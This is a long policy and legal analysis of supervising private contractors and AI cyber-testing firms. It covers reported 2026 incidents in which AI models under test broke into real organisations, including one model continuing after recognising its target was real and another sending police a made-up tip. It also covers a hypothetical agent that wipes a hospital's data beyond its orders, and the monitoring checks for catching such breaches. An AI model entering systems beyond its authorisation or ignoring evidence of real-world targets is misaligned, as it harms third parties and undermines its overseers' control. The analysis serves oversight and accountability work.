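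Companies have their own instrument, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, which 58 of them signed in 2010. It limits the use of force and requires vetting, training and incident reports. By 2013 about 700 companies had signed. That year governments, companies and civil society groups founded the International Code of Conduct Association in Geneva to check compliance, but only 135 companies joined at the start. Signing the code had required little of companies, but joining the association meant paying fees and accepting scrutiny. Company membership has stayed far below the number of signatories.

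The association supervises its members through certification, monitoring and complaints. To be certified, a company needs an independent audit against a recognised standard and must give the association further information about human rights risks. The association monitors members by reading their self-assessments, following public reports and sending staff on field visits. Anyone who says a member has broken the code and harmed them can complain. The association usually directs them to the company's own grievance procedure first, and examines whether that procedure is fair and effective. If a company will not put things right, the board can suspend or expel it.

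Complaints have been few, and many have concerned guards' pay and working conditions. Members may behave well, but the number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of abuses, because a villager beaten at a checkpoint may not know the company's name, let alone that she could complain to an office in Geneva.

Expulsion matters mainly when customers care about membership. The State Department therefore made membership a condition of bidding for its main diplomatic protection contract. The Defense Department required its security contractors to meet an auditable standard, and Swiss law requires security companies working abroad from Switzerland to accept the code. A company with other customers can ignore these requirements, as Russia's Wagner Group did. Auditors paid by the companies they inspect also have a reason to be lenient.

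A working group of the UN Human Rights Council has been negotiating an international framework for private military and security companies since 2017, after an earlier group spent years on the question. By 2025 states had not agreed whether it should be binding. Many governments want a treaty, while several that host or hire large security companies prefer to build on the Montreux Document. The group's latest known mandate, from 2023, was for three years.

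### The tests that reached real organisations

AI testing firms have no comparable code. Developers hire them to test how well an unreleased model can attack computer networks, which they do by running it in a simulated network with its safeguards reduced. One of the best known is Irregular, an Israeli company whose assessment of GPT-6 Astra helped confirm OpenAI's own results. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* puts Irregular's staff at roughly 45 and quotes the security executive Katie Moussouris, who compares the people handling such models to Marie Curie "handling radium with her bare hands".

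The first disclosure came in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. Three Claude models had been trying to retrieve a hidden piece of data from fictional companies in Irregular's environment. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. The models entered the systems of three real organisations.

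In the first case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one.

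On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described a similar intrusion in one of Irregular's tests, again into a real website that happened to share the fictional target's name. A day later, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (*Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, Claims Journal, 2026). Meta confirmed Irregular's involvement, but Irregular would not say whether other clients had the same problem (Martin, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026).

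In September Google confirmed that Gemini had also broken into three companies' systems in May. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular confirmed that all four developers' breaches were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July.

Anthropic then found a fourth incident of its own. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's machine in January, also in a test that Irregular had built. The model's own mistake had made the task impossible, and it tried eight times to abandon the task but had no way to leave.

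### Who set up the tests and who was watching

Irregular built the environment, chose the fictional company's name and controlled the network. Anthropic wrote the prompt that said there was no internet access. Neither firm checked that the prompt matched the environment. In July Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two firms. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the cause as a misconfiguration inside the third party's environment. Both descriptions can be true, but the first leaves more of the fault with Anthropic, as the client.

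The firms also disagree about how far the fault extended. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single scenario, in which a name the company had believed to be fictional matched a real domain. Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three July cases, only one of which involved a shared name. If Anthropic is right, choosing better names would not have prevented the other two. Open network access was the common cause, so a supervisor should check that first.

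Nobody was monitoring Anthropic's tests closely enough to stop the incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring of the logs would have revealed the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. Irregular says this is hard because it typically runs thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours, the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and the logs are full of attacks because the models are supposed to attack.

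That makes it harder to judge a model's behaviour from its logs, but a supervisor can avoid much of the difficulty by monitoring where the traffic goes. In a test that is meant to be offline, any connection to an outside address is a breach, whatever the model does with it. Irregular says some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. Those tests need a list of permitted addresses and an alarm for connections to any other address.

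A case at AISI suggests that such monitoring works. In a test that began on 25 July, AISI deliberately gave models internet access, and some of them acted against outside services. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. Three days is a long time for an agent to be uncontained, and AISI did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. But AISI found the problem while the evaluation was running, without being prompted by a scandal at another organisation.

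Constantin concludes that the four developers' cases are mainly about managing a supplier, not about models escaping. That is largely right about how the models got online, but it does not explain what they did next. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. Only the research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into so few cases, but they are enough to show supervisors that a model's own judgement cannot serve as the last barrier.

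### Who noticed, and how long notice took

Neither Irregular nor any of the victims that Anthropic reached in July had detected the intrusions. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to start searching its old records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests that day and had found all three incidents by the next. On 27 July it told Irregular and two of the three victims, but had not yet managed to reach the third. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, so it seems likely that Anthropic's report prompted Irregular's warnings to the other developers.

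| Case | Who found it | From breach to notice | Who told the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | At least 88 days for the earliest, which dates from April | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, January incident | Anthropic, in August | At least six months | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Irregular reported it to OpenAI | Date of breach unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
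| Google | Irregular reported it | About two months until Google knew, four until the public did | Unconfirmed |
| Meta | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Irregular says it "ensured that the affected parties were notified", and OpenAI also says they were, but neither says who notified them. Models from several developers attacked the same real domain, so its owner could have received several notices, or none if each company had left the job to another. A testing contract should make one named firm responsible for notifying victims and require it to send the others proof.

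Delays also occur when no testing firm is involved. On 18 July, while carrying out example tasks on random web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip had gone to a spam folder, so it did little damage, but the police called the delay unacceptable.

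A victim who learns of an intrusion late may be unable to investigate it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at a security company, points out that many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. On that schedule, the organisation that Claude entered in January would have deleted its logs of the intrusion before Anthropic found it.

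### A supervisor's checklist

American agencies have started to describe good supervision. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. The practices cover monitoring, shutdown, evidence, restarting and notice to victims. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them and predicts that they will become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

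The practices centre on incidents in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions, but a supervisor should use a wider definition. A developer could argue that a model told to attack a named company was following instructions when it attacked the real company of that name. The practices also treat actions that an outsider provokes with a hidden prompt as instructed. The owner of the damaged system has the same loss whether or not the action was instructed, so a contract should count any unapproved entry into a system as an incident.

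The table draws on these practices and on the failures in Iraq, Afghanistan and the 2026 tests. It would work for a testing firm or for a company that breaks into criminals' servers under a government contract. The time limits are starting points, and an agency should shorten them for a faster or more destructive agent.

| What to supervise | What to count | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Operations running per trained supervisor | Alerts wait longer than the agent needs to do damage |
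| Set-up | Runs with one configuration sheet signed by client and contractor | Any unsigned run, or any mismatch |
| Boundary | Attempts to get out, made just before each run | One attempt succeeds |
| Logs | Share of all existing runs that somebody has checked | Any batch missing from the total |
| Alarms | Planted breaches that the monitors catch | One missed, or an alert after more than 15 minutes |
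| Shutdown | Minutes from alert to full stop in a surprise drill | More than the contract allows |
| Discovery | Days from breach to discovery, and who found it | More than seven days, or an outsider finds it first |
| Notice | Hours from discovery to telling the victim | More than 24, or no named sender |
| Subcontractors | Share that the supervisor has identified and inspected | Anyone with access who is not on the list |
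| Consequences | Serious warnings still open at renewal | Renewal with one or more open |
| Restart | Past incidents that the new controls catch when replayed | Any that they miss |
| Independence | Parties able to block or edit an outside review | The contractor or its client is among them |

The number of operations one supervisor can watch depends on how much attention each needs. Suppose each operation produces two alerts an hour and a supervisor takes six minutes to deal with an alert. Five operations then fill her whole hour, and with a sixth, unread alerts pile up. She should probably have three, because alerts tend to arrive in bunches. An agency can get the real figures from a week of drills. It should also count the supervisor's other duties, since an official who spends half her day on invoices can watch only half as many operations.

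The share of logs reviewed needs more care than it usually gets, because a small sample will probably miss rare events. Anthropic's July incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. If a supervisor reads a random share *s* of the runs, her chance of reading at least one of the six is 1 − (1 − *s*)⁶. Reading 1 per cent of the runs gives her a 6 per cent chance, and reading 10 per cent gives her a 47 per cent chance. She would have to read about 39 per cent to have a 95 per cent chance.

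No testing firm could check every run for outside connections by hand. If a series of tests has 5,000 runs and each takes ten minutes to read, reading them all would take 833 hours. Finishing within three eight-hour days would take 35 people, which is most of Irregular's staff. Software therefore has to check every run, and people should read the runs it flags, along with a random sample of the rest to catch what it misses.

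The total also has to be complete. Anthropic missed the January incident at first because its search left out a set of transcripts from machines that turned out to have internet access. It found the gap in August while gathering records for METR. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has since searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. A contractor that claims to have reviewed "all relevant logs" should have to show who decided which logs were relevant.

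The agency can test the monitors by staging a breach. It places a harmless decoy outside the permitted area and arranges for a test program to touch it at a time the contractor does not know. If nobody raises an alarm, the agency cannot treat the absence of alarms in the past month as evidence that there were no real breaches. Such drills would have shown Irregular's staff whether their tools could pick out one stray connection among thousands of simulated attacks.

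Many of these checks need the contractor's cooperation, which is easiest to get before it signs the contract. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants called for stronger contract provisions on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. Testing firms usually contract with the developer, so a government that relies on their results may have no right to inspect anything. The government could refuse test results from a firm that does not report these measures.

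Any contractor can improve its figures by reporting fewer incidents. If its average delay looks bad, it can decide that a doubtful event was not a breach, much as the first report on Nisour Square described a shooting by guards as an attack on them. The supervisor should therefore count the incidents that appear in network records or outside complaints but not in the contractor's reports.

An outside reviewer can check the supervisor too, if nobody can silence the reviewer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers might never learn of one that was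 vetoed. METR's separate investigation of the four incidents has better terms. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an initial eight weeks of broad access, including to employees, who may share confidential information. An agency could ask its own contractors for at least that much access, and could allow redactions only to protect victims or to keep an unrepaired flaw secret.

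## Assigning responsibility when an authorised operation does harm

Even a well-supervised operation can go wrong. Suppose the directors of the August programme approve an operation against the gang's rented server, and the security firm's AI agent deletes a storage volume there that also held a local hospital's patient records and drug orders. The hospital works on paper for four days and turns ambulances away. A patient dies on the longer journey to another hospital, and repairs and lost income cost $8 million.

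The law treats this loss differently depending on what the directors approved. In the approved deletion, they authorised the firm to wipe the whole volume, and nobody noticed that it held the hospital's files. In the unapproved deletion, they authorised the firm to remove one program, and the agent wiped the volume because that was quicker. The hospital loses the same amount either way, but it is more likely to be compensated if the firm exceeded its orders.

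### When the company's act counts as the state's

A state is responsible under international law if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The standard rules on attribution are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a UN body of lawyers. Its articles are not a treaty, but international courts often apply them as existing law. Three of them could cover a private company:

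- Article 5 applies when a state's law empowers a person or company to exercise governmental authority and they act in that capacity. One of the Commission's examples is a security firm whose staff guard prisoners.
- Article 8 applies when a person or group acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 applies when the state later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own, which takes more than praise. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that this made it an act of the Iranian state.

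Article 8 does not specify how much control is enough. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ considered the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and armed. The Court held that even selecting their targets and planning their whole operation would not make the United States responsible for their abuses. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses occurred. But the Court held the United States responsible for mining Nicaraguan harbours, because the people who laid the mines were in its pay and acted on its instructions.

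In *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1999), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf, which would make the war an international one. For an organised military group, the tribunal required only overall control, meaning that the state both supported the group and helped plan its military activity in general. For individuals and loosely organised groups, it still required specific instructions or public approval afterwards. In 2007 the ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility because it would hold states responsible for too much conduct they had not directed.

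The security firm is much more like the harbour miners than the contras. The directors approve its target in writing, and the White House memorandum requires companies to act "under the control and oversight" of the government. The approved deletion would therefore probably count as an American act even under the effective-control test. Article 5 may lead to the same result, since breaking into computers for law enforcement is an exercise of governmental authority. The United States could object that a memorandum is too weak a legal basis for such a power, but that would be awkward because its own government wrote the memorandum.

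The United States would probably be responsible for the unapproved deletion too. If Article 5 applies, Article 7 extends the state's responsibility to acts that exceed the company's authority or disobey its instructions. Under Article 8, the Commission distinguishes conduct incidental to the mission from conduct that clearly goes beyond it. Wiping too much of the right machine looks incidental, but emptying an unrelated bank account would not. The United States would gain little by blaming the agent, because the firm chose to run it.

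Close supervision therefore gives the state more control over the firm but also strengthens the legal case against the state. If Washington gave the firm a list of gangs and paid for results, a foreign government would struggle to prove effective control of any one operation. If an official chose the server, watched the run and could stop it, the agency's own records would contain the proof. Supervising less to avoid this would cause more accidents and might not prevent attribution under Article 5. It would also weaken the claim that the intrusion is a law-enforcement agency's own activity, and the programme's legality at home depends on that claim.

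A state can also be responsible for failing to stop private conduct. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible when mines in its waters damaged British warships. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. This duty of due diligence requires a state to make reasonable efforts to stop others from using its territory to violate another state's rights. Britain and Israel have doubted whether the duty is binding in cyberspace. If it is, a government that had vetted the firm and read its reports would struggle to claim that it did not know what the firm was doing.

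The hospital's government would also have to show a breach of international law. An operation that caused deaths might amount to a use of force. Many governments think that less serious damage to computers on their territory violates their sovereignty, but Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a state can breach. If there was a breach, the United States would owe full reparation, but the ICJ can hear a case only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent during the Nicaragua case and paid no damages, and Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991. Only the government can bring this claim, and a government that depends on American aid may decide not to.

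The hospital would have great difficulty suing the United States itself. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims against the American government but excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. The Supreme Court has interpreted this to exclude any injury suffered abroad, even if an official made the mistake in Washington. In the courts of the hospital's own country, the United States would claim state immunity. Many countries make an exception for injuries on their territory, but courts disagree about whether it covers remote hacking. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a claim that Ethiopia had infected a computer in Maryland, because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad. In 2022 an English judge allowed a dissident to sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones.

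### The company's defences in American courts

The firm is easier to sue, because the government's immunity does not pass to its contractors. The firm's best protection comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company building dikes on the Missouri River for the government had washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had stayed within that authority.

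A contractor that ignores its instructions loses this protection. In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the Navy had hired a marketing company to send recruiting texts to people who had agreed to receive them. The Supreme Court refused to shield the company from a claim that it had texted other people too.

In February 2026 the Court decided *GEO Group v. Menocal* (reproduced on FindLaw). GEO ran an immigration detention centre in Colorado, where detainees had to clean common areas without pay or risk up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. When they sued, GEO argued that its federal contract had authorised the policy and that it shared the government's immunity. All nine justices ruled against GEO. Justice Elena Kagan explained that *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defence to liability, not immunity from trial. A contractor whose defence fails before trial must therefore wait until the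 case is over to appeal. The security firm might spend years in court even if it had followed its orders exactly. After *GEO*, Cooper and Chertoff's description of contractors' protection as sovereign immunity is wrong.

A contractor can also argue that federal law displaces the state law it is being sued under. *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the federal contract required it to open outward. The Court created a defence for manufacturers, which applies if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government about the dangers.

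Lower courts extended this reasoning to services that contractors provide in war. The Federal Tort Claims Act keeps the government immune from claims arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime. Some appeals courts concluded that contractors who took part in those activities under military command should have similar protection, even if they had disobeyed the military.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026). Fluor, a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, was responsible for supervising a local employee who turned out to be a Taliban operative. He took tools he did not need for his job, built a bomb on the base and killed five people. The Army found that Fluor had failed to escort him as base rules required. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the blast, sued Fluor for negligence under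 South Carolina law. Justice Clarence Thomas held that federal law did not block the suit if the government had neither ordered nor authorised Fluor's conduct.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent argued that a trial might expose sensitive documents and put commanders on the witness stand, because Fluor planned to blame the military, which had cleared the employee despite his Taliban past. Secret cyber operations would raise the same problem, since the security firm could ask why the directors had approved an operation on a shared machine. The majority replied that Congress could step in if it thought contractors in war zones needed protection.

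The combatant-activities defence would not have suited the firm, because Justice and DHS run the programme in peacetime. The firm would instead rely on *Yearsley*, which could protect it only for the approved deletion, and only if the directors had the power to order it. Whether they did depends on the untested law-enforcement exception in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Thomas mentioned the case of Captain George Little of the US Navy, who seized a Danish ship on orders from the Secretary of the Navy that exceeded what Congress had allowed. In 1804 the Supreme Court held Little personally liable to the owner, even though he had acted in good faith. Congress later reimbursed him, but the firm has no promise that Congress would reimburse it.

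The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets people sue over violations, including those that impair medical care. It covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications. If the law-enforcement exception protects the firm, there was no violation. Otherwise, the hospital can point out that the firm deliberately entered the server without the owner's permission. Deliberate entry would be harder to prove if the agent had strayed into a machine its operators did not know about.

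A court might dismiss any of these claims early to protect state secrets. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by five men who said Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, had helped the CIA fly them to secret detention and torture. The court thought a trial would put state secrets at risk. The government could make the same argument about the programme, since a classified annex governs its targeting.

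### The Abu Ghraib verdict and its reversal

Foreign victims used to have another option, the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which gives federal courts jurisdiction when a foreigner sues over a wrong that violates international law. Three Iraqis used it to sue CACI Premier Technology, which had supplied interrogators to the US Army at Abu Ghraib prison in 2003 and 2004. They argued that the interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" detainees for questioning. According to Fortune (2024), they did not allege that the interrogators had carried out the abuse themselves.

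The men sued in 2008 as part of a larger group. A jury ruled for them in November 2024 and awarded each of them $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, or $42 million in total. By then only two of the original 20 claims were left, both under the Alien Tort Statute (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026 by two votes to one.

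In June the Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute for violations of international norms (Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026)). It left in place its assumption that claims exist for wrongs like the three that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: violating safe-conducts, infringing ambassadors' rights, and piracy. The Iraqis replied that CACI had acted like a pirate by pursuing profit through cruelty without a sovereign's authorisation. The appeals court had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March. But on 28 August it reversed the judgment and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case (Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026)).

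On 30 November the men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to their lawyers' statement, *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (Center for Constitutional Rights, 2026). A victory for them would probably not help the hospital, because the security firm has a government's written approval, which makes it look even less like a pirate. The hospital's better claim is ordinary negligence, under state law or the law of its own country, and *Hencely* strengthens that claim if the firm exceeded its orders.

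### What the August memorandum leaves open

The memorandum offers companies no immunity or indemnity. Cooper and Chertoff point out that it also does not address state computer-crime laws, foreign law or the effect on a company's insurance. Federal officers have some protection from state prosecution for acts they perform on duty, but it is unclear whether private companies share it. No comparable doctrine covers federal crimes, so Cooper and Chertoff think the government would have to address immunity in the contract or a side letter.

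Such a letter could not bind a foreign prosecutor or cancel the hospital's claim. The government would also find it difficult to promise the firm unlimited cover for its losses, because the Antideficiency Act generally stops agencies from committing money that Congress has not provided. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets some agencies indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks in defence work, but it is uncertain whether the law would cover this programme.

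The firm's protection is weakest when its agent disregards the limits set on it. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent bypassing human oversight is operating outside government supervision, so the company could face considerable liability. The same event might still count as an American act under international law, because the rules of attribution can also cover a company that exceeded its authority. American courts ask instead whether the government authorised the particular deletion.

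### Prosecuting the people involved

The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000, the main American statute on contractors' crimes abroad, does not cover an operator who works from an office in Virginia. It applies to serious offences committed outside the United States by people employed by or accompanying the armed forces. In 2004 Congress extended it to other agencies' contractors whose work supports the Defense Department's mission overseas, and the Nisour Square guards later disputed whether protecting diplomats counted as such support. The security firm's operators work inside the United States for Justice or DHS, so prosecutors would have to use ordinary criminal law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

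The Justice Department would then have to decide whether to prosecute people whose operation one of its own officials had approved. The operators could defend the approved deletion by arguing that they had reasonably relied on the official's assurance that it was lawful. Charges would be more likely if an operator had ignored an alarm or falsified a log. A prosecutor with no part in the programme should make that decision.

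Prosecutors in the hospital's country could charge the operators with damaging computers and perhaps with manslaughter. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in a New Zealand harbour, killing a photographer. Two of them pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received ten-year sentences, even though France had admitted ordering the attack. The UN Secretary-General later ruled that France should pay New Zealand $7 million and that the two agents should spend three years on a French island base, but France took both home early.

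New Zealand had its suspects in custody, whereas the firm's operators would be safe as long as they stayed in the United States and it refused to extradite them. They might risk arrest whenever they travelled abroad. The United States could not easily object in principle to another country prosecuting them, because in March 2025 its Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a private Chinese company, with hacking for China's police and intelligence services.

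The law of war applies only in an armed conflict, and a campaign against extortionists is not normally one. If the United States were at war with the hospital's country, the firm's staff would ordinarily be civilians, who lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause enough harm, causes it directly, and is meant to help one side at the other's expense.

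An operator who guided the agent into an enemy air-defence network would probably be taking a direct part in hostilities, so the enemy could lawfully attack her while she did it. If captured, she could also be tried for the intrusion itself, whereas a soldier could not be tried for it if the target was lawful. An engineer who maintained the general-purpose model would probably not be taking a direct part. Deliberately attacking a hospital is a war crime whoever does it, but hitting one by mistake, as in this case, usually is not, though the attacking side must still take feasible precautions.

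The operator would almost certainly not be a mercenary in the legal sense. A mercenary must meet all six conditions in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. She must have been recruited specially to fight in an armed conflict, and must take a direct part in it. Her main motive must be private gain, with a promise of pay well above that of comparable soldiers. She must not be a national or resident of a country in the conflict, a member of its armed forces, or a soldier sent by another state on official duty. An American working for the United States falls outside the definition by nationality alone.

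### What the model's developer owes

If the agent exceeded its instructions, the hospital could argue that the developer had sold a defective product. American courts disagree about whether software is a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability claim over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed. The hospital would have to show that the developer could reasonably have made the model safer. The developer would reply that no known training method prevents every such error, and that the firm should have blocked the command with controls outside the model.

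European Union law will be clearer on whether software counts as a product. A directive that applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of negligence. Only individuals can claim under it, so the patient's family might recover damages but the hospital could not recover its $8 million. The family would have to show that the directive covers a version of the model that the developer supplied only to approved American companies.

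To win a negligence claim, the hospital would need to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. After the Hugging Face break-in and the incidents in Irregular's tests, a developer could hardly argue that an agent leaving its limits was unforeseeable. The claim would be stronger if the agent ran on the developer's servers, where the developer could have monitored it, than if the firm had downloaded an open model and removed its safeguards. But many American courts do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a negligence claim might again help the family more than the hospital. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not fill this gap, because it excludes claims over negligently designed software.

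The defence in *Boyle* would rarely protect the developer. The Court indicated that it generally does not cover stock products, which include most general-purpose models. A version built to precise government specifications might qualify, but a model that wipes a volume when told to delete one program probably does not meet its specifications. Because the defence requires developers to warn the government, it gives them a legal reason to disclose known faults.

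The developer's contract with the firm determines which of them finally pays, but it does not bind the hospital. Suppose the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, which are $200,000. If a court orders the firm to pay the hospital $8 million, the firm can recover at most $200,000 from the developer, even if the model caused the whole loss. A small firm would go bankrupt, and the hospital would then have to seek compensation directly from the developer.

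### Who can bring a case, and where

| Who brings the case | Against whom | Forum | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's government | United States | ICJ or an agreed tribunal | Washington must consent |
| Hospital or patient's family | United States | American federal court | No claims for injuries abroad |
| Hospital or patient's family | United States | Their own courts | State immunity |
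| Hospital or patient's family | Security firm | American court | *Yearsley* if the directors approved the act; secrecy |
| Hospital or patient's family | Security firm | Their own courts | The firm may have no assets there |
| Hospital or patient's family | Developer | American or European court | Proving a defect or negligence |
| Security firm | Developer | The forum named in their contract | Liability cap |
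| American prosecutors | Firm's staff | American court | Official approval |
| Prosecutors in the hospital's country | Firm's staff | Their own courts | Extradition |

The patient's family may have nowhere to bring a claim after the approved deletion. The United States is immune, the firm may have a complete defence, and the model followed its operators' instructions. Only the family's government could bring an international claim, and it may have no court to bring it in. People who never learn why the hospital's system failed are even worse off.

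American officials can sometimes compensate victims voluntarily. When the Justice Department's own law-enforcement officers cause harm that the Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover, the Attorney General may settle each claim for up to $50,000. This power does not extend to harm caused by a contractor's staff. In 2015 an American aircraft mistakenly attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military paid $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury, and approved $5.7 million for a new building. The victims had no legal right to this money and no say in the amounts.

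### Compensation without a lawsuit

Compulsory insurance would ensure that a liable firm could pay. But ordinary liability cover pays only when the policyholder is liable, so it would not compensate the family after the approved deletion. The hospital's own policy may not help either. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function, and some insurers' exclusions are broader. Proving that the US government was behind the operation could therefore weaken the hospital's insurance claim.

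Strict liability would help victims more because they would not have to prove carelessness. If Congress imposed it on the firm and removed the *Yearsley* defence, the firm would charge the government more for dangerous operations, and the higher price would be a useful signal of the risk. But victims could recover little from a bankrupt firm, and cautious companies might refuse to take part.

A state compensation fund could pay victims without deciding who was at fault. If the programme ran 1,000 operations a year, five of them harmed outsiders, and the average loss was $4 million, the fund would need $20 million a year, or $20,000 per operation. But, like an unlimited indemnity, it would give the firm less reason to be careful.

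The best arrangement would make the United States strictly liable for every operation it authorises, because the state chooses the targets and can always pay. It could then recover the money from a firm that exceeded its approval or a developer whose model was defective. Both parts have precedents. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object, or whose territory is used for a private launch, must pay for damage on the ground whether or not it was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. American law requires launch companies to insure against claims up to a set amount, and the government may cover a further amount if Congress provides the money. *Hencely* also notes that Congress has protected contractors in the atomic-weapons testing programme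 from suits, and the law sends those claims to the government instead.

The fund might protect some secrets by paying the hospital through its country's health ministry or a neutral body such as the Red Cross. The fund could not wait for claims, because most victims would not know they had one. After each operation, officials would have to check the logs for damage to outsiders and look for the owners of any system the agent had touched. An independent panel would decide how much to pay.

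## Withdrawing authority from a company the state depends on

If the deletion of the hospital's records showed that the security firm was careless, the agency could withdraw the firm's authority with a single letter, but it might then discover that nobody else can do the firm's work. The Pentagon had a similar problem in 2026, when it took seven months to stop using Anthropic's model Claude after President Trump ordered it to.

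### Why removing Claude took seven months

Claude was the first AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and for over a year it had no competitor there. Two weeks before the break with Anthropic, an official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described a "whoa moment" for its leaders when he warned them how dependent they had become (Fortune, 2026).

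Installing a different model is quick, but Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately and that any replacement needed its own security approval. Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that Palantir had used Claude's coding tool to build parts of Maven, the military's main platform for intelligence and targeting, and would have to rebuild them. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon finished sooner, so either it shortened the reviews or fewer systems needed the full process.

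Many users also resisted. Some delayed the change, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement. Others went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

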